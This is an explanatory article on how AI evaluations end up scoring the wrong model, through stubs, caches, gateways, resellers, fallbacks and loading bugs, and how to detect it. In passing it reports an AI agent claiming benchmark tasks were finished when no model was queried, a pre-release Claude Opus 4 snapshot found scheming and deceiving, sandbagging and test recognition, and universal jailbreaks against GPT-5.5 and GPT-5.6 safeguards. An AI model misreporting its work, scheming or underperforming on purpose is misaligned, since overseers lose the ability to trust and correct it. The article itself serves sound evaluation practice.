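# Evaluations That Accidentally Test the Wrong System, and How to Detect It

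## How an evaluation reaches a model, and where the wrong one can answer

In an AI evaluation, software sends a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, collects the answers and computes a score, which the evaluators publish under the model's name. 0DIN's *Mock LLM* describes a stand-in server that comes with a safety scanner, a program that sends hostile prompts to a language model and counts how many succeed. In "safe" mode, the server gives a harmless reply to every attack, so the attack success rate is about 0%. If evaluators leave the server's address in the settings, they get a near-perfect safety result for a model that never received a prompt.

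The *intended model* is the model, in a stated configuration, that the evaluators mean to describe. The *served model* is the one that produced a given answer. A *substitution* occurs when the two differ for some or all requests. It may be accidental, such as when a setting is forgotten or a name now points to a different model, or whoever runs the server may do it deliberately to save money. A placeholder that returns fixed or empty answers, like 0DIN's, is called a *stub*.

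### What produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that computes with them. Training adjusts the weights, and each copy that developers save along the way is a *checkpoint*. The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and about −4.6 for 1/100. Two models that output the same word usually assign it slightly different log-probabilities, so log-probabilities are better evidence of which model answered than the visible text is.

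The *configuration* is everything other than the weights that shapes the answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question), the decoding settings (which control how the program picks tokens and when it stops), the reasoning effort, the tools, the safeguards, and the numerical precision. *Quantization* lowers that precision by storing each weight in, say, 4 or 8 bits instead of the original 16, which saves memory and money but changes some answers.

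The configuration can greatly change a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested the same checkpoint, Qwen3-8B, on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum answer length. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, which cut off every answer before the end.

A name is a poor way to identify a checkpoint, because anyone can give the same name to another file. A *cryptographic hash* is more reliable. It is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the common SHA-256 function). Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files that share one. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026) encountered the problem with names while running a language model inside a browser tab. The page stored the downloaded model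 under its web address, so when a new model was published under the old name, the browser kept running the old file while the page displayed the new one. The address now includes the model's SHA-256 hash.

### The path of one test item

A test item starts in the *harness*, the software that sends items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. In Inspect, for example, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluator can type the model's name or an environment variable can supply it, as UK AISI's *Using Models* explains. A variable left over from last week's run can therefore determine which model runs today. When a researcher loads a model through the TransformerLens library, the name is only a label. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, the researcher can write anything there without affecting which model runs.

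Wrong model names get into real comparisons. In *My AI Agent Told Me the Benchmark Was Complete*, Gajvoronski describes setting out in April 2026 to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with two cheaper models and discovering afterwards that the configuration specified Claude Opus 4, an older version at three times the price. Before that, the AI agent running the benchmark had reported two tasks as finished and scored, although no request had reached any model because the session lacked the access key.

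The harness may check a cache of earlier answers before it sends a request. When caching is on, Inspect by default reuses an answer for up to a week if the model name, address, prompt and settings match. UK AISI's *Caching* warns that a name such as gpt-5.5 may come to refer to a newer version during that time. If it does, the cached answer comes from the older version.

If the cache has no suitable response, the client library sends the request to an *endpoint*, a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's answers. A single setting can replace the provider's usual address with any other. Because nearly all hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, a server the evaluator never meant to test, even a stub, can reply without causing an error. The library may also change the request before sending it. For example, Inspect drops sampling settings that a model does not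 accept and only issues a warning.

Many requests next pass through a gateway or router, an intermediary that forwards them to one of several hosts. Which weights a model name refers to then depends on the operator. The operator of a LiteLLM proxy, a common kind of gateway, chooses its model names, which need not match any developer's. OpenRouter may spread consecutive requests for one model over several hosts, while Hugging Face's service picks a host automatically and switches to another if it fails. A gateway can also keep its own cache. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes one that answers identical requests with stored responses.

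The link between a model's name and the model that answers is weakest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go, and found their addresses in the code of 187 research papers. Neither the researchers who used them nor their readers can tell from the name alone which model answered.

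The provider runs the prompt through safeguards, often classifiers that screen requests before the model sees them. If a classifier refuses the request itself, the evaluator has tested the classifier. The classifier can also pass the request to a *fallback*, a second model that answers when the requested one declines. Even a genuine refusal can be credited to the wrong component. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, tested safeguards added downstream of a provider's model. Two of them seemed good at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, but the provider's own block accounted for 55.3 points of that ability, and the two added safeguards accounted for −4.3 and 0.0.

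The inference server, which loads the weights and computes the tokens, is the last component a request reaches. It may be serving an old checkpoint or a quantized copy, or it may have loaded the right file incorrectly. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) checked three Falcon-H1 checkpoints for a technical fault and got perfect results at every layer. It then planted 24 faults, and the check found none of them because the model as loaded did not respond to its input at all.

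A server can also run the right weights and still produce a different score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which the same checkpoint's scores on one mathematics test differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines, the programs that run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks bugs and instabilities at the hosting provider as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised.

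The scorer then receives the answer, or whatever was returned in its place, such as an error message, a blank or half a sentence. The scorer may also use a model, and that model can be the wrong one. If the evaluator of an Inspect task assigns no grader, the tested model grades its own work. A model acting as judge may also fail to notice that something is broken. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) added a surplus bracket to between roughly 10% and 60% of a model's programs. The share of programs that a parser could read fell to between 89.3% and 39.9%, while the judge's score changed by at most 0.24 points.

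### Weights, configuration or service

Whether the wrong model answered depends on what the evaluators say they tested. They may mean a set of weights, those weights in a specific configuration, or the whole service customers use, including its routing and safeguards.

Whether an evaluation tested the wrong system can depend on the claim made about its results. When Epoch AI's researchers ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, they found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. It would have been true to say that gpt-oss-120b had answered, but not that it had answered at high effort. The run was also a sound measurement of what customers got when they used Bedrock through OpenRouter.

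Fallbacks produce the opposite pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway. The combined score fairly represents the service, since a customer with the same tasks would have had the same handover, but it is wrong as a score for Fable 5's weights. The evaluators therefore reported "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 alone had answered, separately from composite ones. Separating them was right, but the untouched tasks are not a random sample, because the refusals fell on questions that looked like biology or cybersecurity.

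A score claimed for a model's weights is rarely complete without the configuration, since a single checkpoint produced both 0.08% and 93.18%. A claim about a service also needs a date, because the provider can change the routing without changing the name.

### Errors of another kind

Several well-known faults also produce misleading scores even when the intended model answered every question. The answer key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The scorer may also misread a correct answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a bug in the answer-extraction code that widened a gap from 15 percentage points to 48. Finally, the test questions may have leaked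 into the training data, so that the model recalls answers it should work out. For that reason, the US standards agency NIST does not give developers access to the data in its new evaluation programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026).

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for responses in which the model remarks that it is in a test, and notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Checking names, addresses and hashes would not reveal any of these faults. Conversely, a perfect answer key does not prevent a stub from answering in place of the model.

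### How a few wrong answers move a score

Suppose the intended model would score A on a test, another model would score B, and the other model answers a share r of the requests. If each item takes one request and the substitutions fall on items at random, the expected score is

S = (1 − r)A + rB.

With A = 60%, B = 40% and r = 8%, this gives 0.92 × 60 + 0.08 × 40 = 58.4%. The loss is r(A − B), or 1.6 points.

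A loss of that size is very hard to detect. On a test with n independent questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) from chance alone, which is 3.5 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature on this test, gpt-oss's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine current evaluations that range from 40 problems to 3,000 questions. Even with 3,000 questions, the 95% interval extends almost 1.8 points to either side of the score, and a test would need about 3,600 questions to reduce that to 1.6.

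You also can't work out r from the score afterwards. A share of 4% answered by a model that scores 20% also yields 58.4%, and so does a share of 16% answered by one that scores 50%. Finding r requires a record of which model answered.

A small r distorts agent evaluations more than the formula indicates, because an agent makes many requests during one task. If each of 20 requests has an independent 8% chance of going to another model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%, so most tasks would involve more than one model. If the router keeps each task on a single host, only 8% of tasks are affected. The formula also needs adjusting when substitution depends on the question, as with safety fallbacks. In that case, A must be the intended model's average on the questions it answered, and B the other model's average on the rest.

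When a weaker model answers a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, the intended model looks less dangerous than it is. If a developer had promised extra protections at 59%, a drop from 60% to 58.4% would lead it to omit them. Complete substitution can lower the score much further. On MedQA, a medical exam, Zhang and colleagues measured 83.82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's endpoint and about 37% through the three resellers they tested, although such a gap does not by itself prove that another model answered.

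When the wrong system answers a refusal test, the intended model can look either safer or less safe than it is. The same audit found harmfulness scores about 0.23 points below the official endpoint's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others. A less guarded substitute makes the intended model look unsafe. A stub, a strict filter or a dead connection tends to make it look safe, because many refusal tests give full marks to any harmless reply. The judge in DataRobot's *safety_refusal* benchmark, for instance, counts a deflection as safe. A test that sends only harmful requests cannot distinguish a model that refuses them correctly from one that refuses everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes inflated safety as the default failure of a broken safety evaluation.

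## Deciding which checkpoint and configuration the result will describe

Evaluators have to write down which model they intend to test before anyone can check that it was the one that answered. For a model already on sale, this takes a few lines. It is harder before release, because the model customers will get often doesn't exist when testing starts.

### Why testers rarely get the released checkpoint

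Developers train a language model in stages. The later stages, called *post-training*, teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests, and may continue until shortly before release. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. Outside experts had been attacking it since October, but they worked on a series of snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests (OpenAI, 2024).

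Outside testers also need time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which came out two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how four private organisations attacked that model's safeguards for more than a month while OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response. Useful reports therefore made the final system less like the one the testers had started on.

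Some tests deliberately use a different version of the model from the one customers use. When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it, and on one of SecureBio's tests GPT-5.5 refused so often that the analysis suffered. Developers therefore give testers versions with reduced refusals. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each received one for GPT-5.5. Testing such a version is appropriate for estimating what an attacker could get if the refusals failed, but not how often customers will see a harmful answer.

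Testers may also combine versions. When CAISI's specialists tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills by hand, they used launch versions of the model and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint whenever those refused. This gives a good picture of the capability, but the results come from more than one checkpoint.

### What to write down before the run

The evaluators should decide on and write down the checkpoint's identifier, the configuration, the state of each safeguard, and the released product the result is meant to apply to. They can keep these in a manifest, a machine-readable record of the run.

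If the testers hold the weights, the checkpoint's identifier is a cryptographic hash of them. Otherwise, it is the developer's exact version name, preferably with a hash that the developer computes and provides without sharing the weights. A description such as "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" is too loose. According to OpenAI's April card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 remarked on being in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives Apollo's comparison figure for "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" as 43%. Apollo may have changed the tasks or the definition, since the April figure counts only remarks rated moderate or stronger. It may also have tested a different checkpoint. Neither passage gives an identifier, so readers can't tell whether the checkpoint was the same.

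GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel on each answer. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the experts' consensus answers score 80%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 stayed below that mark when refusals were excluded, while Pro reached 81.67%. The test has 60 questions, so Pro got 49 right, one more than the experts. A one-question difference is weak evidence, but if 80% were the threshold for extra protections, it would decide whether they applied to Pro.

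The computing budget belongs in the configuration too. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still rising at those limits, so a score from such a test describes the model at that budget.

**The safeguards.** "Safeguards on" says too little, because safeguards have versions as well. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, and a universal one works across many requests without redesign. OpenAI measured the attack by the share of tasks it could solve on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark:

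| Safeguards during the attack | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Safeguards at the time of the first internal campaign | 10.0% |
| Safeguards after further changes | 0% |

All three numbers came from the same model and the same attack. An evaluator who recorded only the model's name and "safeguards on" could have reported either 10% or 0%.

The same released model may reach different customers with different safeguards. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers more permissive safeguards than the public, so a refusal rate measured with the public settings does not apply to those researchers. Evaluators should also name the version of any older model they use for comparison. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, whose scores may differ from those published at launch.

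It also helps to write down in advance which changes would require a new test. Once the results are in and the launch date is set, everyone involved has a reason to see the remaining changes as minor.

### GPT-5.5 and the configuration that nobody outside could verify

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but it says UK AISI could not verify the final version's effectiveness because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI's system card does not describe the issue.

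UK AISI's finding therefore describes the safeguards before the changes. The evidence about the safeguards that customers received comes from OpenAI, which reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by external testers. That evidence is useful, but it concerns other attacks and is not a substitute for a second attempt by the team that broke the earlier version in six hours.

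If UK AISI had not noticed the problem, it might have attacked the wrong configuration and published the result as a test of the final one. An evaluator who receives a revised system should first send it a few requests whose correct handling is known, such as one that only the new filter blocks.

For the other outside tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes the versions as follows:

| Tester and subject | Version tested | Stated relation to the released model |
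|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, with biological content filters off | They "differ slightly"; SecureBio plans to rerun its tests |
| CAISI, biology and hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals | Only the word "representative" |
| UK AISI, hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals | Only the word "representative" |
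| Apollo Research, deception | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" | Only the word "representative" |

The phrase "representative launch checkpoint" could mean that the testers had exactly the released weights, a close relative that OpenAI had compared with the release on dozens of tests, or one that OpenAI's staff merely expected to behave alike. OpenAI does not define the term or give a measured difference. A checkpoint may also be representative in only one respect. For example, two checkpoints could solve the same share of hacking tasks but refuse at quite different rates. SecureBio's row is more informative because it includes both an acknowledged difference and a promise to rerun the tests after release, although that is too late to influence the decision to release.

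The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 gives more detail about the testers' access, but no more about which model they tested. OpenAI gave the private testers a custom endpoint that "mirrors product behavior" and let them see in real time how the safeguards classified their requests. This addresses part of what went wrong in April, since testers can see whether a filter is running. SecureBio again tested two pre-release checkpoints, along with a "railfree" version, but this time the passage on its work includes nothing about how they differed from the released model.

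UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every one of several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Here too, the card reports no outside test showing that the launch configuration resisted jailbreaks.

### The o1 system card of December 2024

OpenAI had faced the same problem more publicly sixteen months before GPT-5.5. It published the o1 system card on the day it released the model, and readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several tests. On hacking exercises, o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level tasks and 13% of both the college-level and professional tasks, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%, respectively.

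This was because some of the tests had used an older version of o1. OpenAI disclosed this in the original card, but only in passing. In the section on dangerous capabilities, it described the tested model as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that already had its safety training, but it labeled the model o1 in the tables.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had largely tested something weaker than o1 in a document meant to establish whether o1 was safe to release. OpenAI describes these evaluations as a lower bound on risk, because better prompting or tools might reveal more. Mowshowitz answered that a release decision needs an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers the lower bound further.

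Mowshowitz also quoted roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, who explained that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well than the release, and that the evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities. That defence works only if the tested checkpoint is at least as capable as the released one, but roon was saying it was less capable.

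On 19 December, OpenAI added a list to the card stating which tests had run on "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and which on "o1-dec5-release" (OpenAI, 2024). The tests for disallowed content, the tests of the model's reasoning and the multilingual tests had used the release. The external red teaming (deliberate attacks by outside experts) and the evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for rating dangerous capabilities, had used the near-final checkpoint.

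This corrected Mowshowitz's assumption that the disallowed-content tests had also used the older model, but his main objection still applied. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or below, and the rating that permitted the release came from a checkpoint that OpenAI did not release. He had also guessed that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had tested the final o1, but it had tested an earlier checkpoint.

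OpenAI reasoned that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and later post-training had brought only incremental improvements, including better format and instruction following.

The card contains evidence against that reasoning. OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking exercises largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, so weaker instruction following had held down the earlier checkpoint's score. METR's results also support this. It judged about 70% of the failures it saw to be probably spurious, and these included failures to use the tools correctly. A model that follows formats and instructions better should make fewer such mistakes.

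An unchanged base model gives little assurance that two checkpoints will perform alike, either. OpenAI also tested versions that had gone through different post-training, without the added safety training. On one small task, finding a published genome sequence online, o1-preview succeeded every time with the standard post-training and never with the other. For o1, the two versions tied at 83%. Post-training can change a result completely or not at all, and evaluators can only find out by testing.

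None of this shows that the "low" rating for hacking was wrong. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview "low" despite its higher scores, so the released o1 could have scored somewhat higher without changing category. That margin would have supported a better argument than the one OpenAI made, but OpenAI would have needed to estimate how much the score could rise. It could have done this by rerunning the hacking exercises, which a program can score.

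The list was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and according to a footnote, the card does not cover it.

### Llama 4, Claude Opus 4 and o3

The tested o1 model was an earlier stage of the released one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score from a variant it had tuned separately. The score came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement cited a rating of 1417, which ranked second, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the downloadable Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to please human voters. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta had disclosed the difference, but a reader who took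 "Llama 4 Maverick" to mean the downloadable model would have been badly misled.

Testing the wrong checkpoint can also make a model look worse than it is. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that early snapshots were far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, partly because the developers had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to counter this behaviour. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot that still had the problem, found a great deal of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic corrected the training and argued, from its own tests of similar behaviour, that the final model was in line with other recent models. Apollo's finding was sound for the snapshot it tested, but it was already out of date as a description of the released model when the public first read it.

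In the third case, both the model and its computing budget changed. OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported that it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the foundation tested it again and measured 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that all its computing tiers were smaller than the one tested in December. We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from either change.

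Outside safety testers of o3 had better access. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies' safety practices, that these testers had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

### Retesting the release, retesting a sample, or arguing that little changed

When the released model differs from the tested one, the evaluators can rerun all or part of the evaluation, or argue that the old results still hold.

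A full retest relies on the weakest assumptions. It is worth doing when the earlier result was close to a threshold, when later training involved the ability being measured, or when the developer changed a safeguard because testers had broken it. Testers need the identifier of the released checkpoint, the final configuration and enough time before launch. To retest safeguards, they also need new attacks. If they replay 100 old attacks and none succeeds, a standard rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 3% (3/100) with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those in the set. UK AISI kept finding new attacks after each repair of GPT-5.6, so replaying the old ones would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

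OpenAI has most often described repeating only some of its tests on the final model. For o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports results from a near-final checkpoint for the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and from the launched model for all other tests. This division is sensible because bringing people back takes time and money, while automated tests are easy to repeat. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it had released the same model version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. It then explained that it had run them on an earlier checkpoint and confirmed the automated results on the final one. Zhipu AI and xAI also answered "yes" but gave no explanation, so they may have run the full set of tests on the released model or something less.

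If the evaluators retest only a sample, they should choose the questions at random or by a rule fixed beforehand, and give both checkpoints the same questions, which makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose both models score about 60% on 500 questions. If each answers a different 500, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 6.1 points either way. If they answer the same 500 and disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, and the interval extends 2.8 points either way.

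Two checkpoints may differ even when the measured difference is not statistically significant, because a small enough sample will make almost any difference insignificant. To show that they are equivalent, the evaluators have to state the largest change they would tolerate, say 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. In the example, 500 questions would just suffice if the measured difference were zero. The sample must also cover the abilities that matter, since agreement on school mathematics is little evidence of agreement on hacking.

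For some changes, such as fixing a typo in a product's help text that never reaches the model, a developer can reasonably argue that the old result still applies without running a new test. For a change to the weights, the developer needs to give a full list of the changes, explain why none of them affects the measured ability, and show that the margin between the old score and the threshold is larger than any plausible effect. OpenAI did not give a full list in its argument for o1. It wrote only that the improvements "included" the two it named.

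## Checking for wrong weights, stubs, stored answers and empty replies

Evaluators can inspect the files, the weights in memory and the cache on machines they control, to check directly whether the model they recorded is the one answering. Most of these checks take a few minutes before the run, but a few, such as counting blank replies, need the first results.

### A name that leads to new files

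Evaluators often load a model by a name that stays the same when the weights change, such as a folder called "latest" or a repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A training job may write a new checkpoint into the folder, or the repository's owner may upload new weights. The repository keeps each version under its own identifier, the *revision*, but the loading software fetches the newest version unless the evaluator specifies one. No error appears, and the only symptom may be a score that has changed since the last run.

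The library that maps model names to weight files can also be at fault. In Lightrun's copy of a June 2020 bug report, a maintainer of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, confirmed that it was linking to the wrong weights for ALBERT, an early language model. The maintainer announced a fix 16 days later.

To catch this, evaluators compute the SHA-256 hash of every file they load and compare it with the hash they recorded beforehand. They should include the tokenizer file, which determines how text becomes tokens, because a changed tokenizer gives the right weights the wrong input. They later add the same hashes to the permanent record of the run.

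### Weights that change during loading

A matching hash shows that the right file is on the disk, but the program may still run the model with different weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library first builds a model with random weights, then replaces them with the weights from the checkpoint. Any layer it fails to fill keeps its random values.

A model can load without some of its trained weights when the names in the file don't match the names in the program. In the forum thread *Loading a trained model gives an error that weights are randomly initialized*, a user fine-tuned, saved and reloaded a model. The library warned that it had not used some of the saved weights and suggested training the model. The unused weights' names began with "base_model.model", a prefix that the fine-tuning software adds and the plain model lacks. A model with missing weights still answers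 prompts, so evaluators should treat such a warning as an error until they can explain it.

Sometimes there is no warning. Zhou, in *[nemotron_h] respect _no_reinit flag on dt_bias and out_proj.weight*, describes a 2026 bug in Transformers that affected Nemotron-H, a family of models from Nvidia. The library loaded the checkpoint correctly, then ran its initialisation routine a second time to fill in anything still missing. Here the routine also replaced two sets of correctly loaded weights with random numbers. The model then answered every prompt with a stream of words like "and and and and".

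Zhou demonstrated the fault by comparing one set of weights in the file with the same set in memory. The largest difference was about 26.8, when it should have been zero. The file's hash was correct throughout.

An output of endless "and" is easy to notice, but the effects of other overwritten values may not be. Transformers' *fix* for a similar bug describes how the library loaded image models and then overwrote their stored normalisation statistics with zeros and ones. These statistics keep numbers inside the network on a standard scale. The models still ran but produced incorrect results.

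Evaluators can repeat Zhou's subtraction for every set of weights. If they load the model at lower precision than the file uses, they first need to round the file's values the same way, or harmless rounding will look like damage.

### Adapters that have no effect

Retraining all of a model's weights is expensive, so many developers train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. The most common kind is LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model computes with

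W′ = W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. Training normally starts with B = 0, which makes BA zero and W′ equal to W. A new adapter therefore changes nothing, and Hugging Face's guide to LoRA accordingly describes the default starting point as an identity transform.

A loading mistake can make an evaluation of a fine-tuned model produce exactly the base model's answers. According to Hugging Face's troubleshooting guide for PEFT, its adapter library, a common mistake is to call *get_peft_model*, which attaches a new adapter, instead of *PeftModel.from_pretrained*, which loads the trained one. The evaluators then publish the base model's score under the fine-tuned model's name. If the fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, they would report that the fine-tuned model was still as safe as the base model.

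An evaluator can check whether fine-tuning took effect by sending the same prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned one and comparing log-probabilities. If they are identical, either the adapter is inactive or the training did nothing. In the thread *PEFT fine-tuning on Flan-t5-base model does not change inference results*, for example, a user whose results had not changed noticed a learning rate of 0 in the training log, which would leave the weights unchanged. If every B matrix in the saved adapter file is zero, the training failed. Otherwise, the adapter failed to load correctly.

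Output that differs from the base model's doesn't prove that the right adapter is running. The user beyondguo loaded several adapters in a loop and found that the first gave the same predictions as when loaded alone, but the fourth did not. PEFT has since added two functions for such cases. According to its *FEAT Show adapter layer and model status*, they list which adapters exist, which one is active and which are merged into the base weights.

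A lack of error messages isn't much reassurance either. Red Hat's *vllm Inference is broken in SDG Downstream Agentic Pipeline* describes a product that had always used its adapters in a way that vLLM, a popular inference engine, did not support. Older versions of vLLM ran the adapters without raising an error, even though the fault affected their accuracy. Red Hat's engineers learned of the fault only when version 0.7 began to raise an error.

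The results logged during training provide a better check. In *Different results from checkpoint evaluation when loading fine-tuned LLM model*, a user's classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on validation data at the end of training, but the user could not reproduce this result after saving and reloading the model. Evaluators who have such a figure should run the reloaded model on the same validation data before testing anything else.

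### The last epoch in place of the best

Developers usually train a model for several *epochs*, or passes through the training data. After each one, they measure the model's loss, a measure of error, on separate validation data. When the loss starts to rise, the model is probably memorising its training data, so they stop and go back to the weights from the previous epoch.

In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas describes a bug in this last step, which ChatGPT found in July 2026 while checking a draft blog post. The code was meant to save the weights whenever the loss improved, but it saved only a reference to the weights in use, which kept changing as training continued. Restoring the "saved" weights at the end therefore did nothing, and the test questions went to the wrong checkpoint: the last epoch, when the loss had risen, instead of the best epoch, just before it.

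Thomas fixed the bug by saving a full copy and then retested all 16 models in the comparison, using GPT-5.5 to judge the answers. Thirteen models changed rank. One rose from 11th to 3rd as its score went from 14.66 to 20.72, and another fell from 6th to 11th. OpenAI's two models stayed in first and second place, so the finding that prompted the work, that they beat Thomas's own models, still held.

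The wrong epoch does not explain all of these changes. Thomas had also been computing the validation loss on only the first five batches of data, and he fixed this at the same time. The two models whose scores rose most may have had a wrong training setting in the first run, and both trained for more epochs in the second. The judge's scores also vary by a point or two from run to run.

A developer could have caught the bug by recomputing the validation loss after restoring the best weights and comparing it with the best value in the log. Thomas's code would have returned the last epoch's higher loss.

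### Comparing log-probabilities with a known-good run

All of these faults change the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Evaluators can keep a few dozen fixed texts with the log-probability of each token from a run they trust, such as the developer's own, then recompute these values before each evaluation and compare. lm-eval, a widely used open-source harness, has a function for this that takes a prompt and a continuation. It returns the continuation's log-probability and whether the model would have produced that continuation by always choosing the most likely token.

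Badly damaged weights are easy to detect from the average log-probability of a token. In Thomas's table, OpenAI's medium-sized GPT-2 has a test loss of 3.23, so its average is −3.23. A model that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability would average −ln 50,257, or −10.8. But neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a few hundredths on average, so evaluators should compare log-probabilities token by token.

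They also need to know how much the numbers vary when nothing is wrong, because batch size and hardware change them slightly. They can measure this by running the trusted model twice under different conditions. If the two runs differ by 0.01 per token and the new run differs from both by 0.2, the weights or the configuration has changed.

Evaluators should make at least two of the prompts quite different from each other and confirm that the model's predictions differ too. This catches a model that ignores its input, like those in *The Mask Is Not the Model*.

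The tests catch different faults:

| Fault | Hash of the file | Weights in memory against the file | Log-probabilities against a known-good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name leads to a new file | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The library randomises layers after loading | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The trained adapter is not loaded | Misses it | Catches it if the adapter is included | Catches it |
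| The last epoch replaces the best | Misses it if the wrong weights were saved | Misses it | Catches it if the known-good run used the best epoch |

The last column can't be used for a new checkpoint, which has no known-good run. The evaluator has to rely on the file hash, the comparison in memory and the validation loss instead.

### Running a null model first

Harnesses come with mock models so that developers can test their code without paying for a real one. Inspect's mock model, mockllm, returns a fixed sentence unless the user supplies other answers. If an evaluator leaves it in the settings, whether anyone notices depends on how well a fixed answer scores on the test.

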